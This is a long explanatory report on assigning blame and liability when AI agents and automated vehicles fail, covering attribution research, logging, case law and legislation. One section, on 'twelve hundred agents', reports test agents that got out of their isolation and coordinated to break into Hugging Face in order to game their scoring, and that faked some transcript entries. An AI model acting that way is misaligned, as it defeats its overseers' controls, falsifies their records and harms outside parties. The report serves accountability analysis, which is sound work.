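This is progress since 2025, but some of the gains rest on few cases. Only 58 logs come from hand-built teams, so Guo and colleagues' improvement on those logs, from 24.1 to 31.0 per cent, amounts to four more steps identified correctly.

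The high scores in the last row come from *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers replay the beginning of a successful run exactly and then insert an error, so they know for certain where the run went wrong. Planted errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. Su and colleagues also asked five large general-purpose models directly which step was at fault. The models found it in 53 to 72 per cent of the runs with planted errors, but in only 3 to 12 per cent of the logs from hand-built teams.

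An engineer can use a tool that identifies the right agent two times out of three, because checking a wrong suggestion takes little effort, but the same error rate would be unacceptable for deciding which of several companies should pay.

### Is there always one faulty step?

Low scores may partly reflect disagreement about the right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the team should have approached the task. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code straight away. The paper concludes that earlier tests made models look worse than they are. That is probably true to some extent, but disagreement between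 experts cannot explain why scores also vary so much between sets of planted errors. Guo and colleagues found the faulty step in 80.9 per cent of runs for one type of team and 56.6 per cent for another.

Researchers also define fault differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact, a second agent whose job is to check facts misses it, and a third acts on it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent is at fault because its error came earliest. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would blame the checker because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) holds that whoever accepts an input is responsible for accepting it, which points to the third agent and ultimately to the user.

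Choosing between these rules is a moral decision, although it can look technical. Blaming the missed check makes sense to an engineer who wants better checks. But applying that rule to people could put the blame on a reviewer with 96 seconds per case, or on the Austin operator, no matter how poor the prompt was. Burgess's rule is even harsher on users, who seldom know what they are accepting.

Sometimes no single step is wrong. One agent may report a price in dollars and another may read it as euros because nobody specified the currency. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 logs which found that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as individual models' errors. Software that must pick one agent as the cause will still do so in these cases, and the log may not mention the person who failed to specify the currency.

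### Fuller logs and second runs

Better records make faults easier to trace. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases, developers could not reliably identify the fault because the logs contained what each agent wrote but not what it had received. They built a new set of 220 failures that also records the task, the agents' instructions and tools, each agent's full input, and its exchanges with outside tools. With these records, one method's accuracy rose from 54 to 66 per cent in identifying the agent at fault and from 17 to 30 per cent in identifying the step. The records were meant for debugging, so they have no separate field for whose authority an agent was acting on, which a court would want to know.

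Even a full log shows only what happened. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that to establish a cause, investigators must rerun the system with the suspected cause removed. This applies the "but for" test directly, which nobody can do with a human driver. Rerunning has helped only modestly so far. When Chen and colleagues let their software rerun parts of a failed task, its accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. Models can also answer differently on each run, and a company may have changed or withdrawn the model since the failure.

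Running the code seems to help more with the simpler question of whether the agent was at fault or its task was defective. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, an AI judge that could run the code scored 0.83 for agreement with human experts, compared with 0.93 for the experts' agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But this was in software engineering, where tests can often answer the question, and weaker judges tended to blame the task when the agent was at fault.

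### Twelve hundred agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers work in its offices for six days, two of them from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The three researchers had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

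METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the scoring system. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

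The agents took on different roles. Some coordinated, some carried out assignments, and some recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruit's own task but give the other agents useful information. One coordinator issued about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that coordinator.

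These figures measure activity, not causation. The coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20 per cent to 5 per cent as others became more active around the attack, so the break-in might well have happened without the coordinator. An agent that wrecked its own task in an experiment might have contributed more than one that sent hundreds of messages. A rerun without the coordinator could have tested its effect, but OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved and METR could not query it. Without a test of this kind, the formal methods for dividing blame have no reliable numbers to use.

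The records had other weaknesses:

- **Times.** The transcripts did not give the time of each action. METR had to reconstruct the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones.
- **Gaps.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. By tracing 100 random messages back to their senders, METR estimated that it had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.
- **Falsified entries.** About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better ones.
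- **Unreliable analysts.** There was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The same model had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

OpenAI, the party with the most to lose, also had a large say in the terms. It chose the dates and could remove non-public information, though METR wrote that any removals important to the conclusions were noted. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published and one requested by OpenAI. METR admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

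For anyone dividing blame, the largest omission is the role people played. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced this behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which is an issue in California's lawsuit against the company. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months. Until someone does that, the public knows much more about what the agents did than about which people could have prevented it.

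### Identifiers, logs and recorders

One technical remedy for some of these problems is an *agent identifier*. Each running copy of an agent would carry a code that investigators could trace to the company that deployed it. In the July incident, agents chose their own names, and METR had to match messages to transcripts to work out who sent each one. Those agents all belonged to one company, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. They list standards for agent identity among the things still missing.

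An identifier shows who deployed an agent, but not whether anyone authorised what it did. To show authorisation, each agent would have to pass on a signed record of its permission whenever it delegated a task. The purchasing agent described earlier could then prove to the payment tool that its company had approved a purchase of up to, say, $5,000.

A *tamper-evident log* makes it hard to alter records unnoticed. The computer adds to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. Changing an old entry changes every later code, so if the company regularly deposits the latest code with an outsider, anyone can detect the change. The log does not prevent an agent from falsifying an entry at the moment of recording, so the recording software has to run somewhere the agent cannot reach. It also would not have stopped Cruise from disclosing too little, since Cruise had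 the full video.

Cars can also carry a *driving-mode recorder*. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires this recorder to store the time whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. German law requires cars with automated driving to store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system.

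Such a record can settle who was driving, but it can also mislead. In Tempe, Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. A recorder that logged only the change of control would show that a human was driving at the moment of the crash. Investigators also need to know when the car first detected the hazard and when it warned her. When the operator is remote, they need a record of what was on the operator's screen.

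Every addition of this kind reduces privacy. Position records reveal where people go, and a robotaxi's cameras film passers-by. Recording an operator's screen all day is workplace surveillance, and a full log of what an AI agent received may include a customer's medical or financial documents. Germany limits the problem by requiring deletion after six months, or three years if there has been an accident. A company could also keep a brief record of everything and save the detailed record only for the period around an incident. That works for a crash, which is obvious at once, but less well for agents, whose mistakes may be discovered months later.

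Companies also want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Some secrecy is reasonable, but companies don't need to decide what investigators see in order to maintain it. Aviation has a better arrangement. The NTSB can listen to an airliner's full cockpit recording, and US law forbids it to release the audio but lets it publish a transcript of the relevant parts.

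## Who pays or is punished under the law?

After an accident, one party may have to pay compensation while another is punished. After the crash in Tempe, Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, but prosecutors charged only the driver. A claimant seeking compensation usually has to show that each part of the case is more likely than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Under some rules, even a careful company may have to pay, without anyone deciding that it deserves blame.

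### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose the Waymo car in Austin had hit and injured a pupil. The family would have three main routes to compensation.

The first is *negligence*. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, break an American negligence claim into five parts, which would apply here roughly as follows:

1. **Duty.** Waymo had to take reasonable care towards people near its cars.
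2. **Breach.** It fell short, for example by combining two questions in one prompt after its cars had already passed other school buses.
3. **Factual cause.** The car would have waited if Waymo had taken more care.
4. **Legal connection.** An injured child was a foreseeable result of that particular carelessness.
5. **Damage.** The child suffered an actual loss.

The third part would probably be the hardest, because Waymo holds the records of how its software used the operator's answer.

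The second route is *product liability*, where the family would have to prove that a defect caused the injury. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida courts use for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Two separate questions on the operator's screen might count as such a design. A manufacturer that failed to warn people about a danger can also be liable, even if the product was well designed.

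The third route is an *employer's liability* for its staff. If the operator was careless while doing their job, the employer has to pay even if it hired and trained them well. This generally doesn't apply to independent contractors, so outsourcing remote operation can change who pays even if the work stays the same. If a staffing firm had employed the operator, the family might have to sue that firm, or show that Waymo controlled the work closely or was careless itself.

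A principal is similarly bound by what an agent does on its behalf, within the authority the principal gave or appeared to give. "Agent" here means a person or company with legal authority to act, which an AI agent is not. Courts can reach a similar result by treating the software as the company's own means of acting. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

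### Why the machine cannot be the defendant

Courts can give orders only to people and to organisations that the law treats as persons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an AI system is neither, so it cannot be a defendant, bear legal fault or compensate anyone.

Legislatures could make AI agents legal persons, since companies already are, despite having no minds or bodies of their own. But a company has assets that a court can seize and managers who can carry out the court's orders. Giving legal personality to an AI agent with no money would mostly help the company that deployed it, which could route its riskiest work through the agent and leave victims unable to collect damages. Burgess imagines the law treating AI agents first as artefacts, then as minors and much later as responsible individuals. The last step would do little for victims unless the agent also had to carry insurance.

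### Splitting a loss of $100,000

When several parties are at fault, the law needs one rule for the victim's share of the fault and another for the defendants' shares, and the choice of rules can matter more than the percentage assigned to each party.

Suppose a robotaxi injures a pedestrian, causing $100,000 in losses. A jury finds the pedestrian 10 per cent at fault for stepping out without looking, the robotaxi company 30 per cent, and a bankrupt maintenance contractor 60 per cent.

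| Rule on the victim's fault | Rule between the defendants | Most the company can owe | What the pedestrian collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | Several liability | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative negligence | Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Comparative negligence | Joint and several liability, only for a defendant at least 51% at fault | $30,000 | $30,000 |
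| Contributory negligence | Any of these | $0 | $0 |

*Comparative negligence* reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault, here to $90,000. *Contributory negligence* bars the claim if the victim was at fault at all. Many US states compromise by barring claims only above a certain share of fault or at it. With a 50 per cent bar, a pedestrian who was 49 per cent at fault could still claim $51,000, but one who was 50 per cent at fault would get nothing.

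Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share, so the pedestrian loses the contractor's share if the contractor cannot pay. Under *joint and several liability*, the pedestrian can collect the whole $90,000 from either defendant. The company could then try to recover $60,000 from the contractor, but would fail here because the contractor cannot pay. Joint and several liability can be hard on a wealthy defendant, who might have to pay nearly everything despite being only 1 per cent at fault. Under several liability, the loss can fall on a victim who was mostly blameless and had no say in which contractor the company used.

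Shapley shares shrink as more parties enter the calculation, and several liability has a similar effect. If the company persuades the jury that a software supplier was also at fault, the company's percentage may fall, and the pedestrian has another party to pursue. Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can collect the full award from any liable party that has the money, however the jury divides the fault.

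Florida's comparative fault statute, as published by FindLaw, lets a defendant assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit, even an unnamed party, if the defendant describes that party as specifically as possible. This matters in networks of AI agents, where nobody may be able to identify an agent's owner. The defendant must prove the absent party's fault, so vaguely blaming somebody else's software should fail. But if the defendant proves it, the victim loses the absent party's share of the damages unless they can find that party and sue it.

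Defendants who already have a contract with each other may not need a court to divide the damages between them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the developer of an AI model and the company that deploys it can agree in advance who will pay for a malfunction. That agreement cannot reduce an injured pedestrian's claim, because the pedestrian was not a party to it.

### A dropped phone in Key Largo

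*Benavides v. Tesla* illustrates how these rules apply. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had turned on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car's sensors detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car gave no warning and did not brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

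McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. He knew that stopping at signs was his job. He also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla had evidence that the driver was not supervising Autopilot properly. In three months, his car had recorded 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off because he had ignored its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the final trip he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have caused another. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on this road.

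In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the victims, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury could assign him a share anyway, and Tesla did not have to pay it:

| | Loss found by the jury | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
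| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | | $242.6 million |

Under full joint and several liability, the victims could have pursued Tesla for the whole $129 million, less any credit for McGee's settlement. The victims' status as bystanders also mattered. If McGee had injured only himself and sued, Florida's current statute would have barred his claim because he was more than 50 per cent at fault. Marquette Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver found 67 per cent at fault would collect nothing.

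A jury doesn't have to calculate its percentages, and nobody knows how this one reached 33 percent. It may have considered causation, carelessness or both. Using the formulas for degrees of responsibility would at least require a jury to state its assumptions, but jurors might find it harder to agree on a causal model than on a number.

### Was Tesla's share fair?

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented it. District Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal was pending as of July, according to the latest entry in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's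 *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

The victims had argued that the car should have had software that restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that none of these was standard in 2019. Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the company made the product. Braking for objects beside the road could also cause false alarms and rear-end collisions.

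The objection is strong against the braking theory, because one of the victims' own experts never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged. It is weaker against the other two theories. General Motors had sold a Cadillac with a driver-facing camera and a map-based restriction to highways since 2017. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had also recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better.

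Causation is harder for the victims to prove. Their experts accepted that switching Autopilot off on this road would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that he could have dropped his phone in any car, so the victims had to rely on the argument that Autopilot made him complacent. The 23 strikeouts make that plausible, though they are equally consistent with a driver who would have been careless in an ordinary car. Assigning the company a third of the fault seems defensible because it kept detecting the same misuse and let it continue.

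The punitive damages are a separate issue because they are meant to punish. According to Tesla, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. Tesla also argues that state law caps the award at three times the compensation it owes after the reduction for McGee's fault, or about $128 million. If the cap were based on the victims' full loss of $129 million instead, the $200 million award would be well under it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive award to three times compensation. Cutting the punitive award would not necessarily change the 67–33 split.

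### Deciding in advance who answers for a car

The verdict in *Benavides* came more than six years after the crash. Some legislatures have tried to settle some questions of liability before crashes happen.

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a *user-in-charge* is someone who is inside a vehicle and in a position to control it while an authorised self-driving feature is driving. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, but remains responsible for matters such as holding a licence and being sober.

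The immunity depends on the *transition demand*, which is a takeover request with a deadline:

| When the offence happens | Can the user-in-charge be convicted for the driving? |
|---|---|
| The car is driving and has made no demand | No |
| The car has made a demand and the transition period is still running | No |
| The period has ended and the user has not taken over | Yes, unless the offence results from the car failing to cope safely with the missed handover |
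| The user has taken over | Yes for their own bad driving, but not for a situation the car created if they then drove with reasonable care |

Users also lose the immunity if they tamper with the equipment to use the feature where it is not authorised.

The same *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to impose requirements designed to ensure that people, including users with disabilities, can perceive a demand to take over and have enough time to prepare and do so. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. These conditions make the rule much fairer than one that blames whoever is in the driver's seat. They would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot required him to supervise throughout.

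A user who claims immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. The evidence will usually be in the car's data, so a user without access to it could lose a defence that the law is meant to give them.

Each authorised car must also have an *authorised self-driving entity*, normally expected to be its manufacturer or software developer, with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. When no user-in-charge is needed, a *licensed operator* will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. This suits cases like Austin, because the company would be responsible for noticing a hazard even if its remote operator did not know about it. If a car commits a traffic infraction, ministers can suspend its authorisation. The immunity does not cover remote operators, who are not in the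 vehicle.

Most of this is not yet in force. Rules for permits to run automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The government plans to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, TaxiPoint reports. An earlier law, in force since April 2021, already covers compensation. If an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims directly, so they don't need to find the fault in the software. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the insurer can reduce the payment for the victim's own negligence and then recover money from whoever was responsible.

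Germany's law on driverless vehicles, in force since July 2021, requires a *technical supervisor*, a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor need not watch continuously. If the car cannot go on without breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a minimal risk condition, propose possible manoeuvres and send the supervisor the data needed to judge them. The supervisor must assess the proposal, respond to warnings about the state of the car, and contact the passengers if it enters a minimal risk condition.

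Naming one person as supervisor could create a moral crumple zone, but German law reduces that person's financial risk. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries without proof of fault, up to €10 million for an accident caused by an automated driving function. The keeper must also have insurance that covers the supervisor's liability. A supervisor who approves a dangerous manoeuvre can still be sued for negligence or prosecuted, so it matters a great deal how clearly the car presents the choice.

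California's rules focus on the company that holds the permit. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn, but they had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine, but the department can restrict or suspend permits, a power that ended Cruise's driverless service in the state. Companies must also keep a communication link to their driverless cars and answer calls from emergency services. The ordinary rules on negligence and defective products still govern compensation.

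### Defective software in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive will continue to cover older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Free, open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity.

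Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link was likely.

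The defendant can try to rebut each presumption. One company often holds all the records. These rules address that problem and give the company a reason to keep good records.

The directive also imposes joint and several liability, and it does not reduce what a manufacturer owes when a third party contributed to the harm. On the figures in *Benavides*, the manufacturer of a defective car would first owe the full $129 million in compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less for pain and grief.

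Its main limit is that it covers only manufacturers and others in the supply chain, such as importers. A bank or hospital that uses an AI agent carelessly is generally outside it. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped claimants in those cases. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care and that this had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court could have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Victims of careless deployers must therefore rely on national law, which differs between the 27 member states.

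### A duty to keep people in control

The EU's AI Act contains a different kind of rule, which applies whether or not anyone suffers harm. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "High-risk" covers systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
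- stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard or reverse it, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose people with the competence, training, authority and support to do this. Together, the two articles nearly match the conditions for holding a reviewer fairly accountable. A bank employee who has to explain loan refusals but cannot overturn them would not meet these conditions. Companies that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

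The Act sets no minimum time per case, so a company that gives its reviewer 96 seconds for each loan file could still try to argue that it complies. Article 14 also doesn't apply directly to cars, which have separate EU safety rules that future legislation must adapt.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Once they apply, a breach of Article 14 might also help an injured person prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive. Until then, a claimant can cite Article 14 as a description of good practice, but not as a rule the company has broken.

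### When an AI agent does the damage

American law has few rules written specifically for AI agents. One of the clearest is a California law that took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their own conduct was not a cause, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was at fault.

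Those exceptions preserve much of Matthias's argument about learning machines. A developer may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The law mainly prevents companies from treating an agent as a separate culprit, as Air Canada tried to do, and does not make them pay for all unforeseeable harm.

Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI Act divides fault between developers and deployers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the rule applies to discrimination claims about important decisions that automated systems have materially influenced, and each party is responsible according to its relative fault. For example, if a lender used biased software against its supplier's instructions, the lender should bear most of the blame. The rule is narrow and would not cover an AI agent that deletes a customer's files or breaks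 into another company's computers.

California's attempt to hold OpenAI liable for the attack on Hugging Face may test how far the general law applies. The state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Foreseeability is likely to be important, and OpenAI could argue that nobody expected hundreds of agents to coordinate an attack. The state could answer that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had tried to isolate them, so it knew roughly what could go wrong. The lawsuit might also reveal evidence about decisions by OpenAI's staff, which the outside investigation did not cover.

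Congress has not passed a law on this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals as of 4 December. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The article describes only the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, as making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That would fill some of the gap Rossini sees in model developers' liability in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026).

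Three researchers at Harvard propose borrowing from medieval English law on animals. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, explains that they classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them:

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot, which gave businesses false advice about the law | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
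| **High risk** | Pit bull: software that drives a car or prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create further agents outside anyone's control |

If autonomous agents were treated like animals, owners would be liable for both low-risk agents (the Pomeranians) and dangerous ones (the pit bulls), and the dangerous ones would be regulated more closely. The comparison is useful because people have long held owners liable for animals whose individual acts they could not predict. It is less useful for agents without owners (the wolves). Victims need somebody to sue for compensation, so the main protection against these agents has to come earlier, through rules about who may release one and how others can shut it down.

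### Does strict liability punish careful companies?

Several proposals would make whoever deploys or configures an AI agent pay for the harm it does, even if nobody proves they were careless. The main objection is that a company that took every precaution would pay as much for an accident as one that took none.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The deployer could halve the risk by adding checks that cost $30,000 a year. Under strict liability, the checks would save it $50,000 a year in expected payments, so it has a reason to buy them. Under a negligence rule, it also has a reason to buy them if a court would reliably find it careless without them. But if victims could prove their case only one time in five, the deployer's expected payments without the checks would be $20,000 a year, which is less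 than the checks cost. Proof is especially difficult in networks of agents, which is a good argument for strict liability there.

The objection is correct that the careful deployer pays. The company spends $30,000 on the checks and still expects to pay $50,000 for accidents that happen anyway. Under negligence, it would pay only for the checks, and the other $50,000 would fall on the victims, who may have been just as careful and who gained nothing from the agent. Making the company pay compensation is different from condemning it, provided the law reserves punitive damages and criminal penalties for actual fault.

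Strict liability is harder to justify when the deployer cannot reduce the risk. A small clinic that uses a scheduling agent cannot inspect the model behind it. If the clinic pays for a fault in the model, the developer has little extra reason to fix it unless the clinic can recover the money. Burgess notes that suppliers' terms often put the risk of use on the customer, and a clinic is unlikely to persuade a large developer to change them. A strict rule for deployers therefore needs a right of recovery that the supplier cannot remove by contract.

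Companies also warn that liability could discourage safer technology. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls large awards against manufacturers an "innovation tax". This could be a problem if robotaxi companies had to pay for every accident their cars caused while human drivers paid only when careless, because a safer car might then cost more to insure than a more dangerous driver. Germany largely avoids this by making the keepers of ordinary cars strictly liable too, although their maximum payment is lower.

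Nguyen and colleagues suggest a more limited change for the United States, making anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. In the earlier example, a robotaxi company whose careless use of such a system made it 30 per cent at fault would owe the pedestrian $90,000, even in a state that normally limits it to $30,000. A careful company would owe nothing extra, which answers the objection about punishing the careful. But victims would still have to prove carelessness, often from records that the company controls.

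Strict liability with compulsory insurance seems a better fit for robotaxi fleets, because their operators are easy to identify, can spread the cost over many rides, and control both the software and the remote desk. For small companies that use other people's AI agents, a negligence rule with stronger rights to evidence may be fairer, with stricter liability for the developers whose choices affect every customer.

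## Whom do ordinary people and jurors blame?

The jury in the Key Largo crash case put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla, but it did not have to explain its figures. Psychologists study how people reach such judgements by giving them short written accounts of an accident and asking how much blame each party deserves. Some of these experiments have found that people judge humans more harshly than machines, while others have found the opposite, largely because the accounts describe different situations.

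### Two drivers who share a car

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers cars with a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who watches and can override. Either could be a human or a machine. In the first experiment, 786 Americans each read about one type of car and two crashes that each killed a pedestrian. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each caused the death.

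In one crash, the primary driver was safely on course and the secondary driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whoever swerved, human or machine. In the other crash, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. Participants gave human drivers blame scores about 17 points higher than those they gave machines.

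This gap arose because participants judged a machine less harshly when a human was involved. A machine that was driving scored 68 if a second machine supervised it but 57 if a human did, although it behaved identically in both cases. In a second experiment, a machine driving alone scored 76.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with manufacturers. However, the gap was about 11 points when the stories looked like newspaper articles, and only 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults read similar articles. The national sample, which was the most like a jury pool, produced the smallest difference. That difference was statistically significant, and 33 of 40 demographic groups showed a difference in the same direction, but 2.6 points on a 100-point scale is a weak basis for predicting verdicts.

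### One driver alone

A year later, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found the opposite, with people overall blaming automated cars more than human drivers for the same mistakes. Their two experiments had 198 and 317 participants, each of whom read about mistakes by either human drivers or automated cars, but not both.

Participants made allowances for difficulty. In the second experiment, they gave drivers an average of about 73 points of blame for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unusual ones and 47 in complex ones. They blamed machines more than humans in both unusual and complex situations, although one might expect them to excuse a machine in an unusual situation, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stopped vehicle, and a human when there is too much to process at once. They also thought machines were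 more likely to make mistakes, so disappointed expectations do not explain the result. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, though they did not test this.

The number of drivers participants could blame probably explains much of the conflict. Participants in the 2020 study could compare two drivers who had both erred, while those in the 2021 study had only one to judge. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a paper on how people divide blame between those in authority and their subordinates, points out that people who see harm look for someone to blame and may choose the only person available.

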